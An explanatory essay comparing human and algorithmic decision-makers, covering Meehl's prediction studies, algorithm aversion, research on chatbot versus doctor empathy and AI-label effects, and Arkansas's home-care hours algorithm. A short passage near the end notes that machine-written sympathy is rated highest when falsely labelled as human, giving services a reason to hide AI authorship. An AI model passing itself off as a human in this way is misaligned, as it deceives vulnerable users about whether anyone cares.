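# What human decision-makers provide besides accurate prediction, and whether machines can provide it

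## What people want from a decision besides accuracy

Banks, courts, hospitals and employers use software to fully or mostly automate decisions about people. The usual argument for this rests on predictive accuracy, which is how often a decision-maker correctly forecasts, for example, whether a borrower will repay or a defendant will return for trial. But human decision-makers tend to do other things too, such as giving reasons, listening to objections or showing concern. These can disappear when software takes over, even if the forecasts improve.

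Two hypothetical loan offices use the same statistical model and refuse the same applicants. At one office, a refused applicant gets a message with a refusal code. At the other, an employee tells her which facts counted against her, listens to her objection that the income figure leaves out her overtime, and is plainly sorry about the result. The employee has the power to reverse the refusal, but it stands because the overtime is too little to matter. The two offices are equally accurate, so if the second treats its applicants better, it does so for some other reason.

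### The case for the formula

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the accuracy question its lasting form in his 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He asked whether an expert or a formula is more often right when both use the same facts to make a forecast about a person. The expert thinks the facts over, while the formula combines them by a fixed rule. Meehl found about 20 studies that had made this comparison. The formula did at least as well as the experts in every one, according to *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996).

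Some of these formulas were very crude. In the oldest study, from 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave Illinois parolees a point for each of 21 favourable facts, such as having held a job, and added up the points. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that one of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

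Later reviews mostly support Meehl. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of health and behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate than experts on average. In Grove and Meehl's tally of the same studies, 64 favoured the formula, 64 were roughly ties and 8 favoured the expert, although in most of those 8 the expert had extra information.

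Statistical models have a smaller advantage over human judgment in medical prognosis. *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination* (2024), a review of 41 studies, compared how well doctors and models distinguish patients who will have some outcome from those who won't. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models had a median score of 0.73 and the doctors 0.71. The models were better at calibration, which means that about 30% of patients given a 30% risk have the outcome, but only four studies compared the two on this. The reviewers rated 39 of the 41 studies as having a high risk of bias, so the near-tie is weak evidence, but it is still a reason not to assume that formulas always predict better than people.

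Recht thinks the victory, where it occurs, follows almost from the rules of the contest. Write $x$ for the facts on file, $y$ for the outcome (1 if the borrower repays, 0 if not), and $q_x$ for the share of people with file $x$ who repay. A forecaster who sees only the file has to give everyone with that file the same forecast $p$. The average score on that group is then

$$q_x\,S(p,1) + (1-q_x)\,S(p,0),$$

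where $S(p,y)$ is the score for forecasting $p$ when the outcome is $y$. The only thing in this expression that depends on the borrowers is $q_x$, which is a rate, and estimating rates from past records is what statistics is for. Suppose 80 of every 100 people with a certain file repay. Predicting repayment for all of them gets 80 right. A loan officer who picks out 20 of the hundred as bad risks, with nothing to go on beyond the same file, will on average be right about 64 of the other 80 and 4 of the 20, or 68 in all. Recht calls this "metrical determinism": once everybody agrees to score forecasts by their average, the scoring rule fixes the best method.

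### Why accuracy did not settle who should decide

The derivation also shows that the contest covers only decisions with a short list of possible outcomes, facts that a machine can read, and a score that averages over many people. Meehl knew this and, as Recht points out, never proposed to do away with clinicians, whom he thought indispensable for open-ended questions. Recht adds that a family doctor or a trial judge often weighs benefits that the score omits, and that the person decided about cares more about her own case than about the average.

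Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, objected on moral grounds. In a 1976 book, he granted that computers can make judicial and psychiatric judgments, sometimes correctly, but held that computers "ought not be given such tasks" (reprinted in *The Limits of Computation*). In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), he wrote that he objected to machine psychotherapy because it would lead patients to regard themselves as mere objects.

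Grove and Meehl answered complaints of this kind by arguing that choosing a treatment and talking to the patient are different phases of the work. A doctor who prescribes penicillin because the studies favour it can still be kind. They also called the objection itself inhumane, because caring for someone means wanting what is good for them. In their view, a practitioner who picks a less accurate method because it feels warmer is using the patient for the practitioner's own emotional ends.

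A doctor's sympathy doesn't make up for a wrong diagnosis, and the second loan office, where a model forecasts and a person does the rest, is close to what Grove and Meehl had in mind. But the argument holds only if the person's part can always be separated from the decision. Kind words can follow any refusal, whereas a chance to object means little unless the objection could change the result.

### What the human is supposed to add

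People often mention six things they miss in automated decisions, meaning decisions that software makes wholly or mainly by itself.

Empathy is grasping what another person feels (cognitive empathy) or sharing the feeling (emotional empathy). Sympathy, which many studies call compassion, is concern for someone's suffering and a wish to relieve it. A person can have cognitive empathy without sympathy. A swindler, for example, may understand his victim's fears very well and have no wish to relieve them. Empathy is supposed to help the decision-maker notice what matters to an applicant and explain bad news in a way she can take in. Sympathy is supposed to comfort her, and it may also lead the decision-maker to look for a way to help.

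An explanation gives the reasons for a decision. An applicant who is refused can use it to check for mistakes, contest the refusal or change something before she applies again. A hearing lets her put her case to whoever decides. It can bring out facts missing from the file, and it lets her take part in a decision that affects her.

Presence means that someone is with a person and attends to her while she takes in the decision. It is supposed to spare her from facing it alone, and it lets her ask questions as they arise. Touch is physical contact meant to comfort, such as a hand on the arm. People expect it to calm and to convey care when words are of little use. Presence and touch matter more in hospitals than in loan offices.

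Any of these can have instrumental value, as a means to something else. A hearing may correct errors in the file, and a calm patient may be more likely to follow the treatment. They may also have value in themselves, if people are owed reasons and respect whatever the results. One way to tell which kind of value is involved is to hold the results fixed and ask whether anything is still missing. The two loan offices lend to the same people. Someone who thinks the first office wrongs its applicants probably believes that respect matters in itself, or else is thinking of other effects, such as distress.

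A machine can replace a hearing if the hearing is only a way to collect facts and the machine collects the same ones. But if the applicant is owed another person's attention, measuring results won't show that a machine has provided it.

The instrumental claims need evidence too, and some of the evidence on hearings is discouraging, because meeting someone can apparently make a decision-maker more confident without making them more accurate. In a 1943 study that Grove and Meehl describe, college counsellors predicted freshmen's grades from test scores, school records, personality inventories and an interview with each student. An equation that used only an aptitude score and the high-school record did about as well as the counsellors for women and better for men. Grove and colleagues likewise found that experts did relatively worse against formulas when the data included clinical interviews.

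Sometimes a person should overrule a formula. Meehl's example was a professor who has just broken his leg, after a formula predicted that he would go to the cinema on Friday. Anyone who knows about the leg should overrule the formula, and a hearing is where such a fact would come out. Grove and Meehl doubted that experts find many such facts, because if experts overruled the formula rightly more often than wrongly, they would be more accurate than it overall, and they aren't. But they conceded that experts also depart from formulas through inconsistency, and that these errors could outweigh a smaller number of correct overrulings. They knew of no study that had addressed the question. A person could also listen and leave a formula to weigh the evidence, since a formula can take a clinician's rating as an input.

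Hearings, reasons and respectful treatment are all part of procedural justice, which is the fairness of how a decision is reached rather than of its outcome. The two loan offices have the same outcomes but different procedures. A person can think an outcome fair and the procedure unfair, or lose her case and still accept that she had a fair chance. Researchers have run experiments with AI systems in the role of judge to test whether a machine can give her that chance.

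### When preferring a human is a mistake

People often choose a human over a more accurate formula. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named this tendency "algorithm aversion" and traced one cause of it in five experiments. In one, 361 people played business-school admissions officers and forecast how well real students had done. First, one group saw 15 of a statistical model's forecasts beside the true results, a second made 15 forecasts of their own and saw the true results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10.

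In all five experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, an algorithm forecast better than a human. Yet people who had watched the algorithm work were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. The researchers concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake.

*People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, which covers nine experiments with 4,820 participants, identifies another reason people choose humans over algorithms. Each additional unit of error matters less to people than the last, so they favor methods with some chance of a near-perfect answer. In hard-to-predict fields, this can lead them to pick an erratic human over a steadier and better algorithm.

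In the admissions experiment, the preference was a mistake by the participants' own standards. The experimenters paid only for accurate forecasts, and no applicant was waiting for a reason or a hearing, as a real applicant might be.

According to *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024), preferring a human decision-maker appears to be a serious mistake when the algorithm performs better at the goal in question. It may or may not be a mistake when nobody knows which performs better, and it does not seem to be one when the human performs better. The paper also allows that reluctance to use algorithms may show what people want from decisions more broadly, and that the advantages and disadvantages of algorithms may go beyond accuracy. Some people, for instance, think a human should decide about bail or asylum.

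For moral qualms like these, Sunstein and Gaffe suggest showing people robust data on how well the algorithm performs. This should persuade someone who thinks the human is more accurate, but it won't persuade an applicant who accepts that the algorithm is accurate and still wants a hearing. In the survey behind *In Praise of Computation*, people split about equally between a human and an algorithm. Many moved towards the algorithm after learning something about it, but many did not. Those who didn't may have been stubborn, or they may have wanted something other than accuracy. Lowens, in *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, similarly attributes algorithm aversion to a "task mismatch" rather than to inaccuracy or confusion, as earlier accounts had.

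The largest reviews find that the preference for humans over AI depends heavily on the setting. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin et al., 2025) combined 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI, by 0.27 standard deviations, when they thought it was more capable than humans and that the decision didn't need to be tailored to the individual. Otherwise they preferred humans, by 0.50. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled experiments on consumers and found an average aversion to AI of 0.21. They said this aversion was changing rapidly, so older results may not apply to people who now use chatbots every day.

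The part about tailoring is ambiguous. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025), an announcement of Qin and colleagues' findings, gives the example of patients who prefer a human doctor to a more accurate AI system for identifying skin cancer. It cites both patients' belief that medical decisions require an understanding of their unique circumstances and their need to be recognised as unique individuals. Better data could remove a patient's fear that the system will overlook something about her, since that is a worry about accuracy, but a patient who wants recognition wants something other than accuracy.

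### Three questions about any replacement

When software takes over a decision from a person, it helps to ask what the person contributed, how that contribution worked, and whether a machine has reproduced it. The hardest of these questions is how the contribution worked. Suppose the second loan office replaces its employee with a chatbot, which sends the applicant a clear and kind letter.

Some of the letter's effect comes from its content. If she learns from it that a smaller loan would have been approved, she can use that information whether a person or a machine wrote the letter.

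Some of the effect may depend on who she believes wrote the letter. She may find it comforting because she thinks a person put effort into it, and lose that comfort when she learns that software wrote it. Researchers can measure this by giving two groups the same text and telling one that a human wrote it and the other that an AI did. The difference between the groups' ratings is the label effect. To test the effect of the content, researchers compare human-written and AI-written text under the same label or with no label.

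Some things people want from a decision may require an actual human, regardless of what the applicant believes. An employee who signs a refusal can answer for it and lose her job over it. Some people claim a right to a human decision, and even a convincing imitation of a human would violate that right. Sympathy may also require a human, because it consists in actual concern. If the software has no concern for the applicant, the letter doesn't express anyone's sympathy, even if the applicant never finds out and feels much better after reading it.

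## Sympathy in writing: chatbots that answer patients and people in distress

Anyone can post a medical question on Reddit's r/AskDocs forum, where volunteer doctors answer many of the posts. Ayers, Poliak and colleagues used this forum for an early and much-cited test of machine-written sympathy, *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (2023). They took 195 questions that doctors had answered in October 2022 and gave each one to ChatGPT that December, three weeks after OpenAI released it.

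One person had splashed bleach into an eye and was afraid of going blind. The doctor replied that it sounded like the person would be fine, advised flushing the eye, and gave the number of a poison line. ChatGPT wrote three paragraphs, which began with "I'm sorry to hear that", explained how to rinse the eye for at least 15 minutes, listed symptoms that would need urgent care, and ended by saying that blindness was unlikely. On a five-point scale for empathy, the doctor's answer averaged 2.33 and ChatGPT's averaged 4.67.

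Three health professionals judged each pair of answers, which were unlabeled and in random order. They preferred ChatGPT's answer in 78.6% of the 585 evaluations. By their average scores, 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers were empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors'.

These figures don't support a general judgment of doctors, because the doctors on the forum were volunteers answering strangers. Their replies averaged 52 words, against ChatGPT's 211. A doctor writing to a patient she has known for years might do better, or at least differently. The replies were also rated by five clinicians who had co-written the paper, rather than by patients, and the clinicians scored empathy with a single unvalidated question.

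The raters may also have guessed which answers came from the chatbot. Ayers and colleagues removed giveaways such as "I'm an artificial intelligence", but the chatbot's style remained. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a study in which physicians outperformed ChatGPT in advising on medicines, three evaluators tried to identify the chatbot's answers and succeeded 209 times out of 210.

Still, the result has held up with other raters and newer models. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* repeated the comparison with a large online sample instead of clinicians, and these raters also found the chatbot's replies more empathic. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, assessors compared doctors' replies on Reddit with those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and gave the doctors more negative ratings for empathy than they gave either model.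 GPT-5 did worse than Gemini on empathy, so newer models are not always more empathic.

### What patients thought of the answers

Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, reviewed ten studies from 2023 to early 2025. Only four had empathy scores that the reviewers could combine. On average, readers in those four studies rated the AI text 1.02 standard deviations higher for empathy (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.60). None of the ten studies was a randomised trial, and none followed patients over time.

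The review adds to Ayers and colleagues mainly by including ratings from patients. In one study, 64 patients read answers to 100 real questions without knowing who had written them. They gave GPT-4's answers 4.18 out of 5 for empathy and the doctors' answers 2.70. In another, 1,133 people with multiple sclerosis compared answers from ChatGPT and from neurologists, using a validated questionnaire scored from 10 to 50. ChatGPT's answers scored 1.38 points higher, a statistically reliable but small difference on a 40-point range, and the patients were about equally satisfied with both.

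A third study, on inflammatory bowel disease, found almost no difference between ChatGPT, which scored 3.98 out of 5, and the specialists, who scored 3.95. Richter and colleagues suggest that these specialists may simply have written kind answers. When the material came from consultations with several turns, evaluators found ChatGPT less empathetic than the doctors. Most of the evidence, however, comes from single replies to single questions, which is the easiest setting for a chatbot.

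In the study with 64 patients, doctors who checked the answers judged a few of GPT-4's to be potentially harmful, though fewer than of the human experts' answers. The patients couldn't tell which answers these were and rated them highly. A frightened reader may well take a considerate tone as a sign of competence.

A second review, *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025), covers more studies and reports a similar average. Of its 15 studies, 13 favoured the chatbot and two, both in dermatology, favoured the humans. The pooled difference was 0.87 standard deviations, or roughly two points on a ten-point scale. Most raters were clinicians, students or people standing in for the patient. The one randomised trial compared reception nurses with a chatbot whose replies a human expert supervised, so the expert deserves some of the credit.

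### How the text earns its ratings

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next, using patterns from a huge amount of human text. Companies then train it further to give answers that people rate highly. Condolences, encouragement and reassurance are common in human writing, and readers like them, so it is not surprising that a model produces them readily. Because it does not get tired, it produces them just as readily at the end of a night shift.

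*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* coded what each forum reply did. The chatbot's replies contained more validation, meaning statements that the person's worry makes sense, and more signs of active listening, such as restating the problem. They more often praised the person for seeking help and encouraged them to follow up. They also contained fewer orders and seemed less hurried.

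People who hear about a friend's trouble often try to fix it. Yin, Jia and Wakslak had outside raters compare human and AI replies to people's difficulties. The AI replies gave more emotional support and fewer practical suggestions. Advice can be useful, but someone who wants to feel heard may take a quick solution as an attempt to end the conversation.

Length probably accounts for part of the chatbot's lead. When Ayers and colleagues looked only at the doctors' longer answers, the chatbot's share of preferences fell from 78.6% overall to 71.4% against answers of above-median length, and to 62.0% against the longest quarter. They concluded that the chatbot still leads when doctors write longer answers. But three-quarters of the doctors' answers were no longer than 62 words, while three-quarters of ChatGPT's had at least 168. Most of the "long" human answers must still have been much shorter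 than the chatbot's, and the trend suggests that the gap would be smaller at equal length.

A study of plastic-surgery questions in Howcroft and colleagues' review tested length more directly by having ChatGPT write full and brief versions of its answers. Medical students rated the full version as more empathetic than the answers of surgeons and other staff, but the brief version did not differ significantly from the human answers. A single study can miss a modest difference. But if brevity removes most of ChatGPT's advantage, the forum doctors largely lacked time, which is a problem that could be remedied in practice and would not show that doctors are bad at empathy.

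### The label effect

All of this concerns what people think of a text when they don't know its source. Telling them the source changes their answers.

In *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), Yin and colleagues asked people to describe a complex situation they were dealing with. Each person received a reply written by either a human or Microsoft's Bing Chat, labeled as coming from a human or an AI. Some labels were false, so the researchers could separate the effect of the words from the effect of who people believed had written them. The AI's replies made people feel more heard and better understood than humans' replies did, but labeling a reply as coming from an AI reduced both feelings.

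The two effects were similar in size, so they roughly cancelled. Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, point out that people who received correctly labelled replies felt equally heard by humans and by the AI. This is the most relevant comparison in the experiment for an organisation that is honest about its chatbot.

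*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies, with 6,282 participants, in which a model wrote every reply and only the label, human or AI, varied. In the first study, 725 people described a recent emotional experience, then waited 60 seconds for a reply they believed either another participant or an AI was writing. Those who believed a person wrote the reply found it more empathic, by 0.34 standard deviations. Across the nine studies, the human label also led to more positive feelings and fewer negative ones.

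Zhao (2025) found the same effect in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, an outside check done as a class project at Stanford. It repeated the first study with 272 people and a newer model and found a difference of 0.47. Both groups rated the replies above 8 out of 10 on average, so people still liked the replies even though the label lowered their ratings.

The size of the label effect depends on what the reply expresses. Rubin and colleagues also instructed the model to stress different kinds of empathy, according to *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, an account of the research from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, where some of the team work. When a reply mainly showed an understanding of the person's feelings (cognitive empathy), the label made almost no difference. When it claimed to share the feelings (emotional empathy) or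 expressed care (sympathy), people rated it lower if it was labeled as AI. This reaction is reasonable, because a machine can show that it understands someone's grief by describing it correctly, but the description is no evidence that it shares the grief.

One explanation for the label effect is that people read a kind message as evidence about its sender. Let $m$ be the message. A reader who wonders whether the sender is a warm person or a cold one can reason by Bayes' rule:

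$$\frac{P(\text{warm}\mid m)}{P(\text{cold}\mid m)}=\frac{P(m\mid \text{warm})}{P(m\mid \text{cold})}\times\frac{P(\text{warm})}{P(\text{cold})}$$

Suppose that 60% of warm people would write such a message and only 15% of cold people would bother. Receiving it then multiplies the odds that the sender is warm by four. Now suppose that an AI tool can write the message at a click, and that 75% of warm people and 50% of cold people use it to send one. Receiving the same message now multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

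*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) tested this idea with messages of apology and blame, some labelled as written with AI help. Participants estimated how likely each message was to come from a warm sender and from a cold one. They treated the labelled messages as weaker evidence of the sender's character. When no human sends the message, there is nobody whose warmth the reader could infer.

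Not every experiment has found a label effect. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) asked people to rate advice to a friend facing a break-up, half of it written by humans and half by GPT-4. In their first experiment, with 641 participants, readers preferred the AI's advice whatever the label, and the label had no significant effect on any rating. The researchers saw this as a challenge to the earlier work.

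There are reasons to doubt that the challenge succeeds. The researchers had to exclude nearly a third of the original participants, who could not recall what the instructions had told them about the author. The rest rated the quality of the AI's advice at an average of 4.13 out of 5 when it was labeled as human and 3.91 when it was labeled as AI. The gap was in the usual direction but missed a strict threshold for significance. When the researchers repeated the label on every page in a second experiment with 500 people, the AI label lowered ratings of quality by 0.26 standard deviations and of emotional empathy by 0.21.

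Those numbers are close to what others have found. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) measured a drop of 0.27 in perceived empathy when medical advice carried an AI label. The studies therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The label seems to lower a reply's ratings by between a fifth and a half of a standard deviation. In Festor and colleagues' second experiment, the AI's better text raised quality ratings by 0.53, so its replies were rated higher even with the label. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, the gain from the AI's text and the loss from the label were about equal.

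The studies also differed in whether participants had a personal stake in the replies. Festor and colleagues' readers judged advice for an imaginary friend, while those of Yin and Rubin received replies about their own lives. Ovsyannikova and colleagues also used outside raters, who rated AI messages as more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders even when they knew the source. People may care more about who is answering, and less about the prose, when the trouble is their own. The lay readers of the forum replies don't fit this pattern, however, because they were outsiders too and still showed a label effect.

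Being told that a partner is an AI can change how people behave as well as the ratings they give. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had 492 students spend 15 minutes exchanging answers to set questions with an unseen partner. The partner's answers came from real students or from a Google model playing students it had invented. On the more personal questions, participants who thought the model was human felt closer to it than to the real students, probably because the invented students disclosed more about themselves. Participants who believed they were talking to an AI still felt some closeness, but less, and wrote shorter answers.

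### Choosing a human anyway

In most of these experiments, the researchers decided whose reply each participant would get. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let participants choose the source and always told them the truth about it.

Participants in the first study read 20 short scenes and imagined themselves in each. In one, they go to tell their father at last how much they care about him, and find that he has died in his sleep. After each scene, they picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI" and read a reply from that source. Undergraduate research assistants had written the human replies, and GPT-4o, a later ChatGPT model, had written the AI replies. Participants then rated how empathetic the reply was and how much it made them feel comforted, cared for and validated.

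The second study repeated this with students. The third used better human replies, some by crisis responders and some by members of the public whose writing had impressed earlier raters. In the fourth, people described six situations from their own lives, chose a human or an AI to respond to each, and received replies to one or two of them within a day or so. The last column of the table gives the AI's lead on a seven-point scale, averaged over six ratings for Study 1 and for empathy alone in the other studies.

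| Study | Participants | Writers of the human replies | Choices that went to the human | AI's lead in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | Undergraduate assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 196 | Undergraduate assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| 3 | 195 | Crisis responders and selected members of the public | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| 4 | 148 | Members of the public | 58.4% | 0.26 |

People chose the human more often but rated the AI's replies higher, which Wenger and colleagues call the "AI empathy choice paradox". The preference for the human was consistent but mild. In Studies 1 and 4, about a quarter of participants picked the AI most of the time. However, giving people 20 free draws from two decks encourages them to try both, which would pull the figures towards 50% and make the preference look weaker than it is.

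The last column also shows how much the AI's lead depends on who the human writers are. The AI led undergraduates by more than 0.8 points, but led crisis responders and other good writers by less than 0.2. A headline saying that AI is more empathetic than people could be true of the comparison with undergraduates and nearly false of the comparison with these stronger writers.

Letting participants choose who replied also weakens the ratings, because they rated an AI reply only when they had asked for one. Suppose someone takes a bereavement to a human and a bad day at work to the AI. A few kind sentences help more with a bad day than with a bereavement, so the AI would score higher even if the two writers were equally good. The comparison in Study 4 also had to leave out anyone who sent every situation to the same source, including the people most opposed to AI, who never received an AI reply.

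Random assignment avoids this problem, and when Yin and colleagues randomly assigned readers to honestly labeled text, AI and humans tied. Some of the AI's lead in the choice studies may therefore come from selection, but not all of it, because AI text also does better when readers are assigned to it and don't know the source.

Wenger and colleagues also asked people how much effort they thought each reply took. People thought the AI had put in more effort than the humans, although a model produces a paragraph in seconds. Some may have answered as if a person had written the text, since a long and careful message normally takes work. Replies that seemed to take more effort got higher ratings, and this link was stronger for human replies than for AI replies. In Study 2, each extra point of perceived effort went with 1.00 more points of empathy for a human reply and 0.59 for an AI reply. This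 is only a correlation, and people may credit effort to replies they already like, but it fits the idea that effort means more to people when a person made it.

Many people who choose a human reply over a chatbot's are making a mistake if they want the reply that will score highest a minute later, much like the people in the forecasting experiments who turned down a better algorithm. But they may want something that the ratings don't measure. Rubin and colleagues offered people an immediate AI response or a delayed human one, and many chose to wait. They expected a human to understand them better, care more and leave them less lonely. Some chose to wait just to have a human read what they had written, without replying, so the quality of the reply can't explain their choice.

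### When a person sends the machine's words

Many proposals for hospitals and helplines would keep a person in charge and have AI write drafts. Ayers and colleagues suggested that chatbots draft messages for doctors to edit. *Human 2.0?*, a review of AI and well-being, provides some evidence that this kind of help works. It describes a randomised trial in which people replying to someone in need of emotional support received AI suggestions as they wrote. Their replies were more empathic than those of a control group, especially among people who had struggled at first.

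Koko, an online service where people in distress receive short supportive messages from other users, tried something similar. In January 2023, its co-founder Rob Morris wrote on Twitter that the company had let helpers draft messages with GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and that about 4,000 people had received them. According to Morris, recipients rated these messages higher than those people wrote alone, and response times fell by half. Koko still withdrew the feature, because the messages stopped working once people learned that a machine had helped write them. Morris thought this was because simulated empathy feels empty.

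The posts angered readers who thought that Koko had experimented on vulnerable people without their informed consent. Morris replied that the company had not put anyone in conversation with GPT-3 without their knowledge. The episode is weak evidence about empathy because it rests on a founder's summary, with no controlled comparison between people who knew GPT-3 was involved and people who didn't.

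Controlled experiments have since had similar results. Reis and colleagues found that readers rated medical advice as less empathic, by 0.26 standard deviations, when it was labeled as coming from both a human and an AI than when it was labeled as coming from a human alone. They rated it no better than advice labeled as coming from an AI alone. A doctor who edits a chatbot's draft and says so may therefore get no credit for her work.

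Patients may feel less empathy from a doctor who uses AI to draft her replies even if she doesn't tell them. Some of Rubin and colleagues' participants who received a reply labeled as human suspected, without any prompting, that AI had helped to write it, and the more they suspected this, the less empathy and support they felt. Zhao did not clearly find this pattern, but had a much smaller sample. If Rubin and colleagues are right, undisclosed AI drafts also harm people who never use them, because once patients know that such tools are common, they will have some of the same suspicion about a doctor who writes every word herself.

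### Whether a machine can sympathise

The experiments measure whether readers perceive sympathy in a text. Some philosophers and psychologists think a machine has no sympathy to perceive.

Carlos Montemayor, Jodi Halpern and Abrol Fairweather argued in 2022 that empathic AI faces obstacles "in principle", which better engineering would not remove. In Festor and colleagues' account of the argument, a program can imitate cognitive empathy by recognising and describing an emotion, but it cannot have emotional empathy because it doesn't experience what the other person feels. The psychologist Anat Perry, one of Rubin's co-authors, added an argument about effort in a 2023 commentary, *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*. As Wenger and colleagues summarise it, empathy takes effort for humans, so giving it to someone signals that they matter. A model that can answer everyone at once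 doesn't have to give anything up to answer one person.

Michael Inzlicht, Daryl Cameron and two colleagues took the other side in *In praise of empathic AI* (2024). They argued that empathy should be judged by whether the person in distress feels cared for and comforted, and that arguments about "real" and "fake" empathy don't help with that. People tire of other people's pain and avoid it when they can, whereas a chatbot is available at any hour, doesn't tire and responds with steady quality. Inzlicht and Cameron later co-wrote the study with the two decks and, to their credit, reported a preference for humans that doesn't support their case especially well.

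Both sides can cite the label effect, but it doesn't settle the matter. Perry can say that people value a reply less once they know that nobody felt anything. But people's attitudes may be wrong, or may change. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, a published reply to Perry, makes this point by arguing that a mother's empathy has value whether or not her child recognises it as genuine. Similarly, some people dislike psychologists but could still benefit from therapy.

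The example also poses a problem for Inzlicht and colleagues. If a mother's empathy has value that her child doesn't notice, then the recipient's feelings are not the only thing that matters. A child whose indifferent mother pretends perfectly to care may feel just as loved, but most people would still say that the child is missing something.

One objection is that human sympathy is often an act. A receptionist says "I'm so sorry" forty times a day, and a tired doctor may pick the right words and feel nothing. If the words comfort the patient anyway, it seems unfair to call only the machine's version fake. Perry's argument about what a person gives up to offer sympathy partly answers this. The doctor still spent time on this patient that she could have spent on something else, and she might have been moved. But the objection seems right about a form letter with a printed signature, which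 lacks whatever the chatbot's condolences lack.

Whether machine sympathy deceives people depends a good deal on how it is labelled. "I'm sorry to hear that" under a clear AI label misleads few adults, at least about who is writing. Without a label, or with a false one, it leads the reader to believe that someone is concerned when nobody is. Unfortunately, the false label also works best. Readers of the forum replies perceived the most empathy when a chatbot had written the answer and the researchers said it came from a doctor. Kleinert and colleagues' participants felt closest when a machine's answers were attributed to a student. A company that tunes its service for high comfort ratings will therefore have a reason to hide that a machine is writing, and Kleinert and colleagues call for safeguards against this kind of use.

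Confiding can be easier when nobody has to make a sacrifice to listen. In *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI*, a 20-year-old man who had turned to ChatGPT after his father's death said that he opened up more because "I didn't feel I was being a burden". He also said that he could tell no real human was behind the messages. People who are ashamed of their trouble, or who think they have used up their friends' patience, may well feel the same.

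The claim that recipients benefit also needs better evidence. Almost every study collected ratings within minutes of a single exchange, usually between strangers. Festor and colleagues note that their participants were in no acute need of empathy, and Kleinert and colleagues excluded people with mental health problems. Wenger and colleagues ask how an AI reply would compare with one from a friend, which nobody in these experiments received. A chatbot may write better replies than a stranger and still be a poor substitute for someone who knows the person. Ratings taken within minutes also can't show whether a lonely user would be less lonely after six months.

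Concern also tends to continue after the message expressing it is sent. A doctor who is worried about a patient may look at the file again that evening, ring the next day or decide on a different treatment. Ratings of how warm a paragraph sounds don't measure any of these later actions.

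## Sympathy that changes the decision: home-care hours in Arkansas

Sympathy helps most when the person who feels it has the power to act on it. In Arkansas, nurses who visited disabled people at home used to decide how many hours of paid help each person would get. In January 2016, the state kept the visits but handed the decision to an algorithm.

Medicaid, the US public health insurance program for people with low incomes, pays for aides to bathe, dress and feed people who might otherwise have to live in a nursing home. Each state sets its own rules for allocating this care, as Osman, Paul and Weil explain in *Calculated Need*, which compares five states' algorithms.

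### From answers to hours

Until 2013, Arkansas nurses asked about 30 questions and then set a person's home-care hours, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a guide to the program by lawyers who represented people in it. From 2013, nurses asked more than 280 questions but still chose the hours, up to about 48 a week for older people and 56 for younger ones. From 2016, nurses asked the same questions, but software calculated the hours.

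The nurse entered many of the answers as scores. For eating or using the toilet, for example, 0 meant that the person managed alone, 3 that they needed limited assistance, 4 extensive assistance and 6 total dependence. A kind of flowchart used about 60 of the items, including some diagnoses and treatments, to put each person into one of 23 groups. Everyone in a group got the same hours. For some people, scoring 3 instead of 4 on a single item meant losing dozens of hours a month.

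Researchers had designed the groups, but Arkansas officials chose how many hours each one received, and they later admitted in court papers that they had lost the data behind their choice. Most people were limited to fewer than 40 hours a week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018), with more for those who relied on breathing machines or intravenous feeding. So the state both took away the nurses' judgment and set new amounts. With more generous amounts, the same algorithm would have hurt far fewer people.

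Bradley Ledgerwood, a small-town alderman with cerebral palsy, needs help to eat, dress and change position. His parents provide it, and the program used to pay for 56 hours a week. *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (Brown, Richardson and colleagues, 2020) reports that the algorithm gave him 32, although his condition had not changed. Tammy Dobbs, who also has cerebral palsy, lost 24 hours a week too. Ethel Jacobs was 90, bedridden with advanced dementia, and fed through a tube. Her hours fell from 46 to 35, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016).

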